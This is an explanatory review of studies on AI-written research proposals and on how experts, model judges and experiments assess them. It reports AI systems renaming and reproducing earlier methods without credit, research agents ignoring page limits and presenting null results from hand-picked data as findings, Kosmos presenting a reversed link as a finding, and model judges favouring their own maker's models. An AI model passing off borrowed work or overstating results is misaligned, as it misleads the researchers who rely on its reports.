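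The feasibility scores are questionable. The judge gave almost full marks for budget and technique, while the human experts in Saraogi and colleagues' study gave no workflow more than 3.00. The two studies used different proposals and standards, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But Zhou and colleagues checked their judge against people only on novelty, not feasibility, and in Ideation Arena, model judges agreed with experts least on feasibility.

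The novelty check is weaker than it sounds. It used 600 papers from three major machine-learning conferences. Gemini converted the peer reviewers' comments on each paper into scores, then separately scored the paper from its title and abstract alone. For novelty of problem and method, the two scores were within one point of each other for 94 to 97% of papers. But the scores averaged around 3 on a five-point scale, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The two scores matched exactly for only 43 to 58% of papers, and the same model produced both.

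Zhou and colleagues also ran CoI-Agent on eight models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, as judge, ranked its own proposals first, and GPT-5 mini ranked those written with GPT-5.4 mini first, so each judge gave first place to a model from its own maker. The two judges otherwise largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for the models and 0.81 for the agents, and both ranked CoI-Agent first among the agents.

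Each survey article in the benchmark listed several open problems. The eight agents running on the same model tended to choose the same one, with 59.4% of their choices going to the most popular problem. When CoI-Agent ran on eight different models instead, that share fell to 40.4%. The model mostly determined which problem a proposal addressed, and the agent determined whether it combined several. If commercial products behave the same way, many users who ask one product for an idea in the same field will get proposals on the same problem.

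The proposals changed with the stated budget. For a robotics topic, CoI-Agent proposed a simulated tabletop when given a student's budget, and simulation plus 240 trials on real robots when given a large laboratory's. For a cheaper topic, it used the extra money only to run more tests of the same kind. All nine proposals in this part of the study stayed within their limits, so users who want a feasible proposal have reason to include their budget in the request.

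AlphaIdeaBench did not test a commercial deep-research product. It tested published research systems, all on a small, fast model.

### Borrowing ideas from other fields

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and several universities, describes a system built specifically for finding ideas. One agent looks for a weakness shared by existing solutions to a problem. A second looks for a field that has solved a similar problem and adapts its method, and a third writes the proposal. In the paper's example, recommendation systems can borrow a method from web search engines, which save time by quickly fetching candidate pages and then carefully ranking only those.

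The team compared the system with others on 277 machine-learning papers published in 2026. They gave each system the problem a paper had addressed and the difficulty earlier solutions had run into, and asked it to propose a solution. All systems searched the same offline database of papers, with the target paper hidden, and had no internet access. The others included two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which kept their own ways of working. They also included several systems that normally carry out a whole research project, which the team told to stop once the proposal was complete.

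The model Qwen3.6-27B scored the quality of each proposal on criteria such as clarity, soundness and impact. For novelty, it judged how hard it would be to derive the central idea from each of three sets of papers: all papers in the database, those from before 2026, and those on the same kind of problem.

| System | Novelty against all papers | Novelty within the field | Average novelty | Quality | Overall |
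|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 68.3 | 17.0 | 51.9 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| IdeaScientist with Opus 4.8 | 77.6 | 54.9 | 69.8 | 85.7 | 77.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 19.9 | 54.7 | 84.4 | 69.5 |
| IdeaScientist with GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 47.7 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| IdeaScientist with a trained Qwen3.6-27B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 80.4 | 74.6 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that their trained system, built on a fairly small open model, beat both Claude Code and Codex. This result depends entirely on the score for novelty within the field. Without that measure, the trained system would average about 74, behind Claude Code at about 77 and Codex at about 78. Ideas imported from other fields will almost always look new within the field, so the measure favours the system's strategy of importing them. The strategy may still be good, since IdeaScientist with Opus 4.8 also beat Claude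 Code on novelty against all papers, and their quality scores were equal.

Two people also compared proposals on 50 of the papers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the trained IdeaScientist to every other team's system running on the same model, and the margin was statistically significant for all of them except DeepScientist. They didn't compare it with Claude Code or Codex, so its ranking against those two comes only from the model judge. When two experts scored individual proposals for quality, their scores correlated at 0.56.

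The study did not include a deep-research product either. Claude Code and Codex share some technology with those products, but the study turned off their internet access. They therefore could not search the web, which is the defining ability of a deep-research agent.

### The charge of disguised copying

A proposal can look new because the agent has renamed someone else's method. To check for this, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts in language technology to assume that each document copied earlier work and to search for the source. Most earlier studies had asked experts to rate how original a proposal seemed.

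The experts scored 50 machine-written documents from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the original researchers and asked them to confirm the match.

| Documents | Number | Confirmed as copied or heavily borrowed |
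|---|---|---|
| New proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated | 36 | 7 |
| Example proposals from an earlier study of AI ideas | 4 | 2 |
| Example papers from the first AI Scientist | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 12 (24%) |

Some of the original authors could not be reached. If the unconfirmed cases are included, the share rises to 36%.

One of the confirmed proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. It followed a 2023 paper step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. The earlier study had used the proposal as a showcase example, and its experts had not noticed the match.

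Software did little better at catching such cases. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the copying. A model given both the proposal and its source recognised the copying 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals they were given. The main difficulty is finding the right paper, which is also a weakness of deep-research agents.

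The study has limits. The experts were told to look for copying, so they may have seen it where there was none. In four cases the original authors lowered the experts' score by two or more points, and the confirmed figure takes those corrections into account. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 37%. Most importantly, the experts examined only machine-written documents. Human researchers also reuse methods, sometimes without knowing it, and without a set of human proposals for comparison, nobody can tell how much worse the machines are.

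### Whether multi-step systems copy less

Saraogi and colleagues respond that this copying is a problem of single-step prompting, in which a model writes a proposal in one go. They argue that extra steps push a system away from the obvious ideas it has seen most often, and they cite the high novelty scores of their best workflows as evidence.

The first part of the reply is mistaken, because Gupta and Pruthi's proposals came from a system with six steps:

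1. It retrieved relevant papers.
2. It generated hundreds of short ideas from them.
3. It removed near-duplicates.
4. It expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals.
5. It ran a tournament to pick the strongest.
6. It searched for similar published papers and discarded any proposal that matched one too closely.

The last step removed only about 1% of the proposals, but experts then traced about a fifth of the new ones to earlier work. The AI Scientist, which produced three of the ten copied example papers, also works in many steps and checks its ideas against published papers.

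The second part relies on the wrong kind of evidence, because Saraogi and colleagues' experts rated how original the proposals seemed and didn't set out to find sources. Experts in the earlier study rated proposals in a similar way and missed the resonance graph. Both groups would give a skilfully renamed method a high novelty score. Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no plagiarism test and suggest one for future work.

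Some indirect evidence points the other way. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from AI research agents with human papers in the same areas. The agents' ideas were more alike, scoring 7.5% lower on a measure of breadth (0.554 against 0.599), and different agents tended to explore the same parts of a field. Gupta and Pruthi found a similar pattern in the titles of the proposals they studied, which varied about three-quarters as much as the titles of human papers. Similar ideas aren't necessarily copied, but these findings make it harder to argue that extra steps lead agents into unexplored areas.

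Nobody appears to have repeated Gupta and Pruthi's search for sources with proposals from a commercial deep-research agent. Such an agent opens and cites the papers it draws on, so it might credit a method it borrows. But it can cite only what it finds, and a proposal can also reproduce a method that the model learned in training from a paper the agent never opened.

### Grant applications and human proposals

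Grant applications are the most demanding kind of proposal, and they are hard to study because funders keep them confidential. FundingClaw, described in a November 2026 paper by Liu, Ge and colleagues, writes them in stages. It reads a funder's template, collects at least 60 papers, works out the case for the project, plans the tasks, and checks the applicant's publication list against three academic databases. This check matters because an invented publication could ruin an application.

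On ten computing topics, using a Chinese funder's template, FundingClaw scored 69.2% on a 78-point rubric and ResearchAgent scored 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals, but two other models gave FundingClaw's proposals 68.4% and 74.2%. Some of the 24-percentage-point gap probably reflects the choice of ResearchAgent for comparison, because it produces a problem, a method and an experiment, while the rubric also awards points for figures and the applicant's record. A simplified version of FundingClaw with the same template and search scored only 7 to 10 percentage points lower than the full system. The comparison included no commercial deep-research agent.

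The best direct comparison with human proposals comes from physics. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, started from eight projects that experts had designed. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too. Four senior physicists scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

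The physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The AI plans scored lowest on feasibility, timeline and risk, at 3.24, but the human plans scored only 3.31 on it. The reviewers noticed irrelevant tools and unrealistic or suspiciously round timelines in the AI plans. The human plans more often cited specific papers or gave concrete values, such as the range of laser energies to try. Two newer AI models scored the same plans and rated the AI plans almost a full point higher than the human ones.

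The average scores were equal, but the results varied widely between projects. The physicists preferred the human plan in five of the eight. The AI plans did best where the human plan was weak, especially in a project on gravitational waves, where the human plan scored 2.4. The AI systems may therefore be most useful to researchers who would otherwise write a poor plan.

This test shows more about planning than about ideas. The AI systems didn't have to find a question, because the experts supplied the title, background and goal of every project, and the reviewers didn't score novelty. The plans were also far shorter than a real application. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary chat versions of the three assistants in mid-2025, with their default tools. There seems to be no comparable test of the commercial deep-research agents, which would search for much longer before writing.

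## How can anyone tell whether a proposed study is good?

Anyone can judge a proposal by asking experts to read it, asking a language model to score it, or carrying out the study. Expert reviews and model scores take minutes or hours and produce opinions, while carrying out the study produces data but takes anything from a night of computing to a school year.

| Test | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
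| Expert opinion | Ten minutes to an hour of a specialist's time per proposal | Earlier work the reader doesn't know, and results nobody can foresee |
| Model judge | A few thousand tokens per proposal | The same things, plus invented facts that the judge doesn't look up |
| Doing the study | Days and thousands of dollars for a machine-learning question, a year or more for 40 schools | A real effect, if the study is too small, and the merits of every proposal nobody tried |

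Running the study can also mislead. By the earlier formula, a trial of school hours needs 118 schools to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations reliably. With 40 schools, a real gain of that size would reach statistical significance a little over a third of the time. A school board that ran the smaller trial would most likely find no significant gain and drop a sound idea. Tests also cover only the proposals someone chooses to try. Experts picked the drugs for Co-Scientist's laboratory tests, so nobody knows how the rest of its list would have done.

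A good study can also disprove its own hypothesis. If 118 schools changed their hours and grades did not change, the proposal was still worth funding. Checking whether a hypothesis is true is therefore narrower than judging the quality of the study.

### How far experts agree with one another

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, published in August 2026, measured how well people and models judge proposals in AI safety, the field that studies and tries to reduce risks from AI systems. They built their test in four steps:

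1. They collected 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched for four-month projects, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards to questions that might have prompted them.
2. The same model wrote new proposals in answer to 45 questions, 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them read each set alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.
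4. The team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart.

That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. For each pair, the confident researcher's preference counts as the right answer. To estimate how well another expert would do, the team used scores from researchers who had read the same proposals but had not discussed them with that researcher. Those scores matched the right answer 77% of the time.

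The 77% is for pairs that the team had selected for being clear. Before any selection or discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that the researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than one in five. The computer scientists who voted in Ideation Arena agreed hardly more often than the safety researchers did at first, so the problem isn't limited to AI safety.

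Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A second reading or a good literature search could fix those. The two largest causes are harder to remove. In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed about what experiments would show, for example whether a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Running the experiment would settle a dispute about results, but evidence can't settle how much weight each criterion should get.

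Some of the noise may come from researchers judging the proposals quickly. They spent 90 minutes reading each group of 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes discussing it, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong made the same calculation and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Even so, using four researchers per proposal took about 90 hours of specialist time for a test with 92 questions.

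### Whether a model can replace the experts

The team then gave the 92 pairs to 19 models at their highest reasoning settings, showing each pair in both orders. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. All the others scored within the range expected from guessing, and the lowest got about 41%.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, about 95% of random guessers would score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest, is better evidence. It also improved by 12 points when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats.

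Fable 5 scored higher on the test than the models released after it, including Opus 5 from the same company. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published that November, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for its employees, though that is only indirect evidence about judging proposals.

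Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to two biases. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favored proposals that answered the question closely, although the instructions told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, a gain of only about three pairs. Showing the models examples of earlier judgments helped some and hurt others. Several models used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

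The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per pair, and the LessWrong reader believed they had no web search. A judge that could spend twenty minutes looking up earlier work might do better, at least on the 9% of disagreements that came from not knowing that work.

Baig and colleagues explain in their summary that they score a model by its agreement with experienced researchers. This would penalize a model with better judgment than those researchers, but the scores are so close to guessing that better judgment is unlikely to explain them.

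### Why consistent judges can still be wrong

A more encouraging result appeared the same month. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran four scientific pipelines, including both versions of The AI Scientist, on 15 proposals written by a fifth system, FARS. Including FARS's own papers on the same proposals, there were 75 papers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each one from 1 to 5 for originality, rigour, clarity and significance, taking 15 to 30 minutes per paper.

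Gemini's and Claude's rankings of the papers correlated at 0.907, where 1 means an identical order. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take this as validation of automated review. But GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the other two at only about 0.32.

Agreement between judges shows that they apply a similar standard. It doesn't show that the standard is a good one. Suppose two model judges rank four proposals about school hours, both simply prefer longer texts, and someone later runs all four studies:

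| Proposal | Length | Judge A's rank | Judge B's rank | Rank by usefulness of the finished study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 words | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3,000 words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 2,000 words | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1,000 words | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The judges' rankings correlate at 1.0 with each other and at 0 with the finished studies. A shared bias of this kind is quite likely because language models learn from much of the same text.

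Agreement was also easy to reach on these 75 papers because one system scored well above the rest. FARS's papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the reviewer, while the other systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.87. Two reviewers who could only tell a complete paper from a broken one would still produce similar rankings. The correlation of 0.961 between each of the two reviewers and the combined score is less impressive than it looks, because the combined score includes their own reviews. Without human scores or experimental outcomes for comparison, nobody can tell whether Gemini and Claude were right or GPT-5.4 was.

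The same doubt applies to AlphaIdeaBench's check against peer reviews, because one model produced both sets of scores. TASTE is a harder test because its labels came from people.

### Comparing proposals with what the field did next

Some teams compare a model's choices with what later happened in the field, rather than relying on opinion. *TastyBench*, an early research update, tested whether models could predict from summaries how quickly papers gather citations. Leading models did poorly. Its team suspects that citation speed is a flawed measure, since papers gather citations for many reasons besides being good.

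In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches and expected success. In earlier tests, too, proposals sounded sensible but gave few of the details that decide whether a study works.

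A proposal can resemble the field's later work without being good, though. A good idea that no one else had would score badly, and if a whole community spent 2026 on a fashionable dead end, a proposal for the same dead end would score well.

### Letting an agent do the research

An agent can carry out a proposed machine-learning study, but someone then has to judge the result. Several developers have used conference peer review for this, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) cites the example of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that twice gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers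 and report only the acceptances.

Their alternative is to take a research question from a finished but unpublished paper. The agent gets the question without the findings, works on it, and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade that paper as if reviewing for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

Kirgis and colleagues did this with two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from what the model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model fees, graphics processors, its own computer and access to the open web.

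The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The engineering had gone well. The agents fixed broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete manuscripts, which nearly all of the team's own collaborators had predicted they would fail to do. They failed in these ways:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dropping good ideas too early | The agent on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5 |
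| Leaving resources unused | Both agents spent well under half of their budget for model fees |
| Answering criticism with caveats | When AI reviewers attacked the design, the agents narrowed their claims and kept the design |
| Not turning back | Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never changed course fundamentally |
| Ignoring instructions | Both papers ran onto a tenth page, past the conference limit of nine |

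The first failure matters most for anyone judging proposals, because the work looked sound at the proposal stage. The original authors noted that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, and the agents' literature review impressed them. The agents went wrong when they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, got null results, and reported them as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called such a leap "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the school example, this would be like trying later hours in three schools and concluding that school hours don't matter.

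This weakness can be hard to see in a written proposal, because "we will test the hypothesis on suitable data" reads well whatever data the agent plans to use. A careful reader should ask for the dataset's name, its size, and the smallest effect it could reveal.

In these runs, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers through some fifteen rounds of revision, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. Its complaints overlapped heavily with the human graders', although it buried the serious ones among many small ones. This suggests that models may criticise research better than they do it. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

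Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less generous towards other approaches. The team had to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. The models are from mid-2026, and the team plans to repeat the work with newer ones.

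### Auditing Kosmos, one hypothesis at a time

In fields with public data, hypotheses can be checked with less effort. Kosmos is an AI system that searches literature, analyses datasets and proposes hypotheses. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation by reconstructing each analysis from the public data.

They measured how often chance would do as well as Kosmos. If Kosmos claimed that the activity of five particular genes predicted something, they drew 10,000 random sets of five genes and counted how many predicted it at least as strongly.

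| Hypothesis from Kosmos | Data | Strength of the link | Random genes doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes beforehand respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
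| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation switches on another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A score from 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat count the first hypothesis as false, the OGT claim as unsupported, the CDO1 claim as well supported and the 12-gene score as uncertain. Concordance is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher risk score relapses first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.613 is modestly better. But 37% of random 12-gene scores separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as sharply as this one did. Many genes track how fast cells divide, and the score may reflect only that.

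Two of these verdicts deserve less confidence than the audit gives them. With only four cell lines, two unrelated rankings will match exactly or be exactly reversed one time in twelve, so four lines can hardly support or refute a hypothesis. Kosmos should not have presented the link as a finding, because it ran in the wrong direction, but the idea remains untested.

The CDO1 result has the opposite problem, because the audit used data that Kosmos had already seen. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because the correlation was strong, comparing CDO1 with random genes is too easy a test. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 0.39% is about 80 genes, and any system that scanned all 20,000 could have picked out one of the 80. Nusrat and Nusrat say an ideal test would use fresh data.

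Still, the audit caught things that a reader would probably have missed. The p53 hypothesis sounds plausible, since cells do need damage signals to activate p53, and Kosmos writes fluently. An expert scoring it from the text alone might well have given it a 4. The audit used a few lines of code and a public dataset to show that the evidence was indistinguishable from noise.

### Hypotheses that have to predict something

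Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, turned this kind of check into a benchmark in October 2026. It has 300 tasks and covers 14 scientific fields. Each task asks for a mechanism, meaning an account of how some process produces what researchers observe. One of their examples is a chemical reaction that slows because molecules gradually block the catalyst's surface. A task works in five steps:

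1. The researchers take a mechanism from a published paper and turn it into equations.
2. They apply the equations to the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset and add noise, which gives realistic observations with a known cause.
3. The agent sees part of the data, with the subject's own terms disguised so that it can't simply remember the paper, and writes a hypothesis in words.
4. A separate model reads only that hypothesis and predicts, for pairs of conditions the agent never saw, whether the response would rise, fall or stay the same.
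5. Software counts the correct predictions.

The second model makes predictions from the hypothesis and never judges whether it sounds good. In the school example, it might have to predict whether later hours help pupils with long bus journeys more than those who live next door to the school. A vague hypothesis gives it little basis for a prediction.

| Hypothesis supplied by | Correct on easy tasks | Correct on hard tasks |
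|---|---|---|
| The researchers, describing the true mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| The idea-generating part of The AI Scientist-v2, same model | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Nobody (a mismatched mechanism) | 38.1% | 39.9% |

The AI Scientist-v2, a workflow built for science, did worse than a general coding agent on the same model. Another scientific workflow, AutoDiscovery, ran on 40 of the tasks and averaged about 112 model calls on each. It scored 27.5% on the easy tasks and 27.1% on the hard ones, compared with 47.1% and 35.8% for Codex. Adding a library of scientific instructions to the general agents also made little consistent difference. Wang and colleagues had found that enforced stages helped GPT-5 on chemistry questions, so stages can help. But neither workflow was designed for this exact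 task, and The AI Scientist-v2 came from machine learning, where the usual task is to invent a method rather than explain a dataset.

The low scores are partly due to agents failing to finish. The general agents had 30 minutes per task, and between 11 and 86 of their 300 answers were missing or invalid, depending on the set-up. Xie and colleagues scored those as if the agent had offered no hypothesis, which gives about 17%. That may be why some agents score below a mismatched mechanism on the hard tasks.

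In two further experiments, scores rose by 10 points when the researchers gave agents a ready-made summary of how the response varied with each condition, but only by about 2 when they told agents to keep careful notes of their own findings. This suggests that the agents' difficulty was overlooking evidence in the data, a problem that careful notes can't fix.

### When the goal can be measured

AI agents look much stronger when success can be measured. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

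Each method's score was the share of the remaining gap it closed. If a model behaves honestly on 60% of test questions and a method raises that to 90%, it has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75%. The best of many methods on one test may have scored well partly by luck, so the team also checked the winning method against deception in other ways. It still worked in a behavioural audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger. This is Anthropic's own result, but the extra checks address the most obvious way it could have been misleading.

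*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found something similar for the design of experiments. The model receives a fixed research problem and decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent runs them, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The baseline was the best attempt by human experts on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it with a computing multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 43 hours of computing to get as far as an expert gets with 100. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end favours the model. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

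Why do agents do so well here and so badly on Kirgis and colleagues' open questions? A measured goal makes bad ideas cheap. Suppose that one of 16 proposals is clearly better than the rest, and a judge must find it through a knockout contest of four rounds:

| Judge | Chance of picking the better of two | Chance that the best proposal wins all four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 6% |
| Best model on TASTE | 60% | 13% |
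| Estimated expert on TASTE | 77% | 35% |
| A reliable measurement | 100% | 100% |

The calculation generously assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that the TASTE labels are right. Even so, a model that picks among its own ideas by reading them gains little over chance. An agent that can run all 16 and compare the scores doesn't need good judgment, only enough time and computing budget. It can also build each attempt on the results of earlier ones.

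However, the measure has to reflect what people want. A school that could measure only attendance would find a timetable that raised it, perhaps by dropping the lessons that pupils skip. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues worked on failures that other people had already defined and built tests for. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, which is the main purpose of a research proposal.

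### What carries over to deep-research products

Deep-research products don't run the studies they propose. OpenAI's agent can run Python on a user's files, so it could calculate how many schools a trial needs or check a correlation against random genes as Nusrat and Nusrat did, but it can't recruit the schools. Some of the findings above therefore apply to these products more than others.

The results on judging proposals carry over best to deep-research products. TASTE used proposals written by a language model, as these products do, and the difficulty experts and models had in ranking them doesn't depend on which software wrote the text. The subject may matter, since AI safety has unusually few settled outcomes, and a chemist might find chemistry proposals easier to rank.

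The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues apply partly to deep-research products. The original authors most liked the agents' literature searches and hypotheses, and these products perform both steps too. But a product usually has well under an hour for them, while the agents had six days. Even then, the agents' final papers cited 16 sources in one case and 36 in the other, compared with 52 and 69 in the human papers. The agents' work failed at later steps, when they chose data and interpreted weak results. A user who carries out a product's proposal has to make those choices, and may not notice that the proposal leaves them open.

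Xie and colleagues' benchmark is a poorer guide because it tests reasoning from data, with no literature to read. It is most relevant to a user who uploads a dataset and asks for an explanation. The successes of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents and of Opus 5.5 carry over least to products that only read and write, since both came from running experiments and learning from each result. Without that feedback, these products can't use whatever skill the underlying model has at improving an idea through trial and error.

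A user can make a proposal a little easier to judge by asking for one that starts with a small pilot and gives the number that would make the researchers stop. For a study of school hours, two schools might start later for a month while a few dozen pupils wear sleep trackers. If the pupils don't sleep longer, the main hypothesis is in doubt before the schools have committed to new bus contracts.
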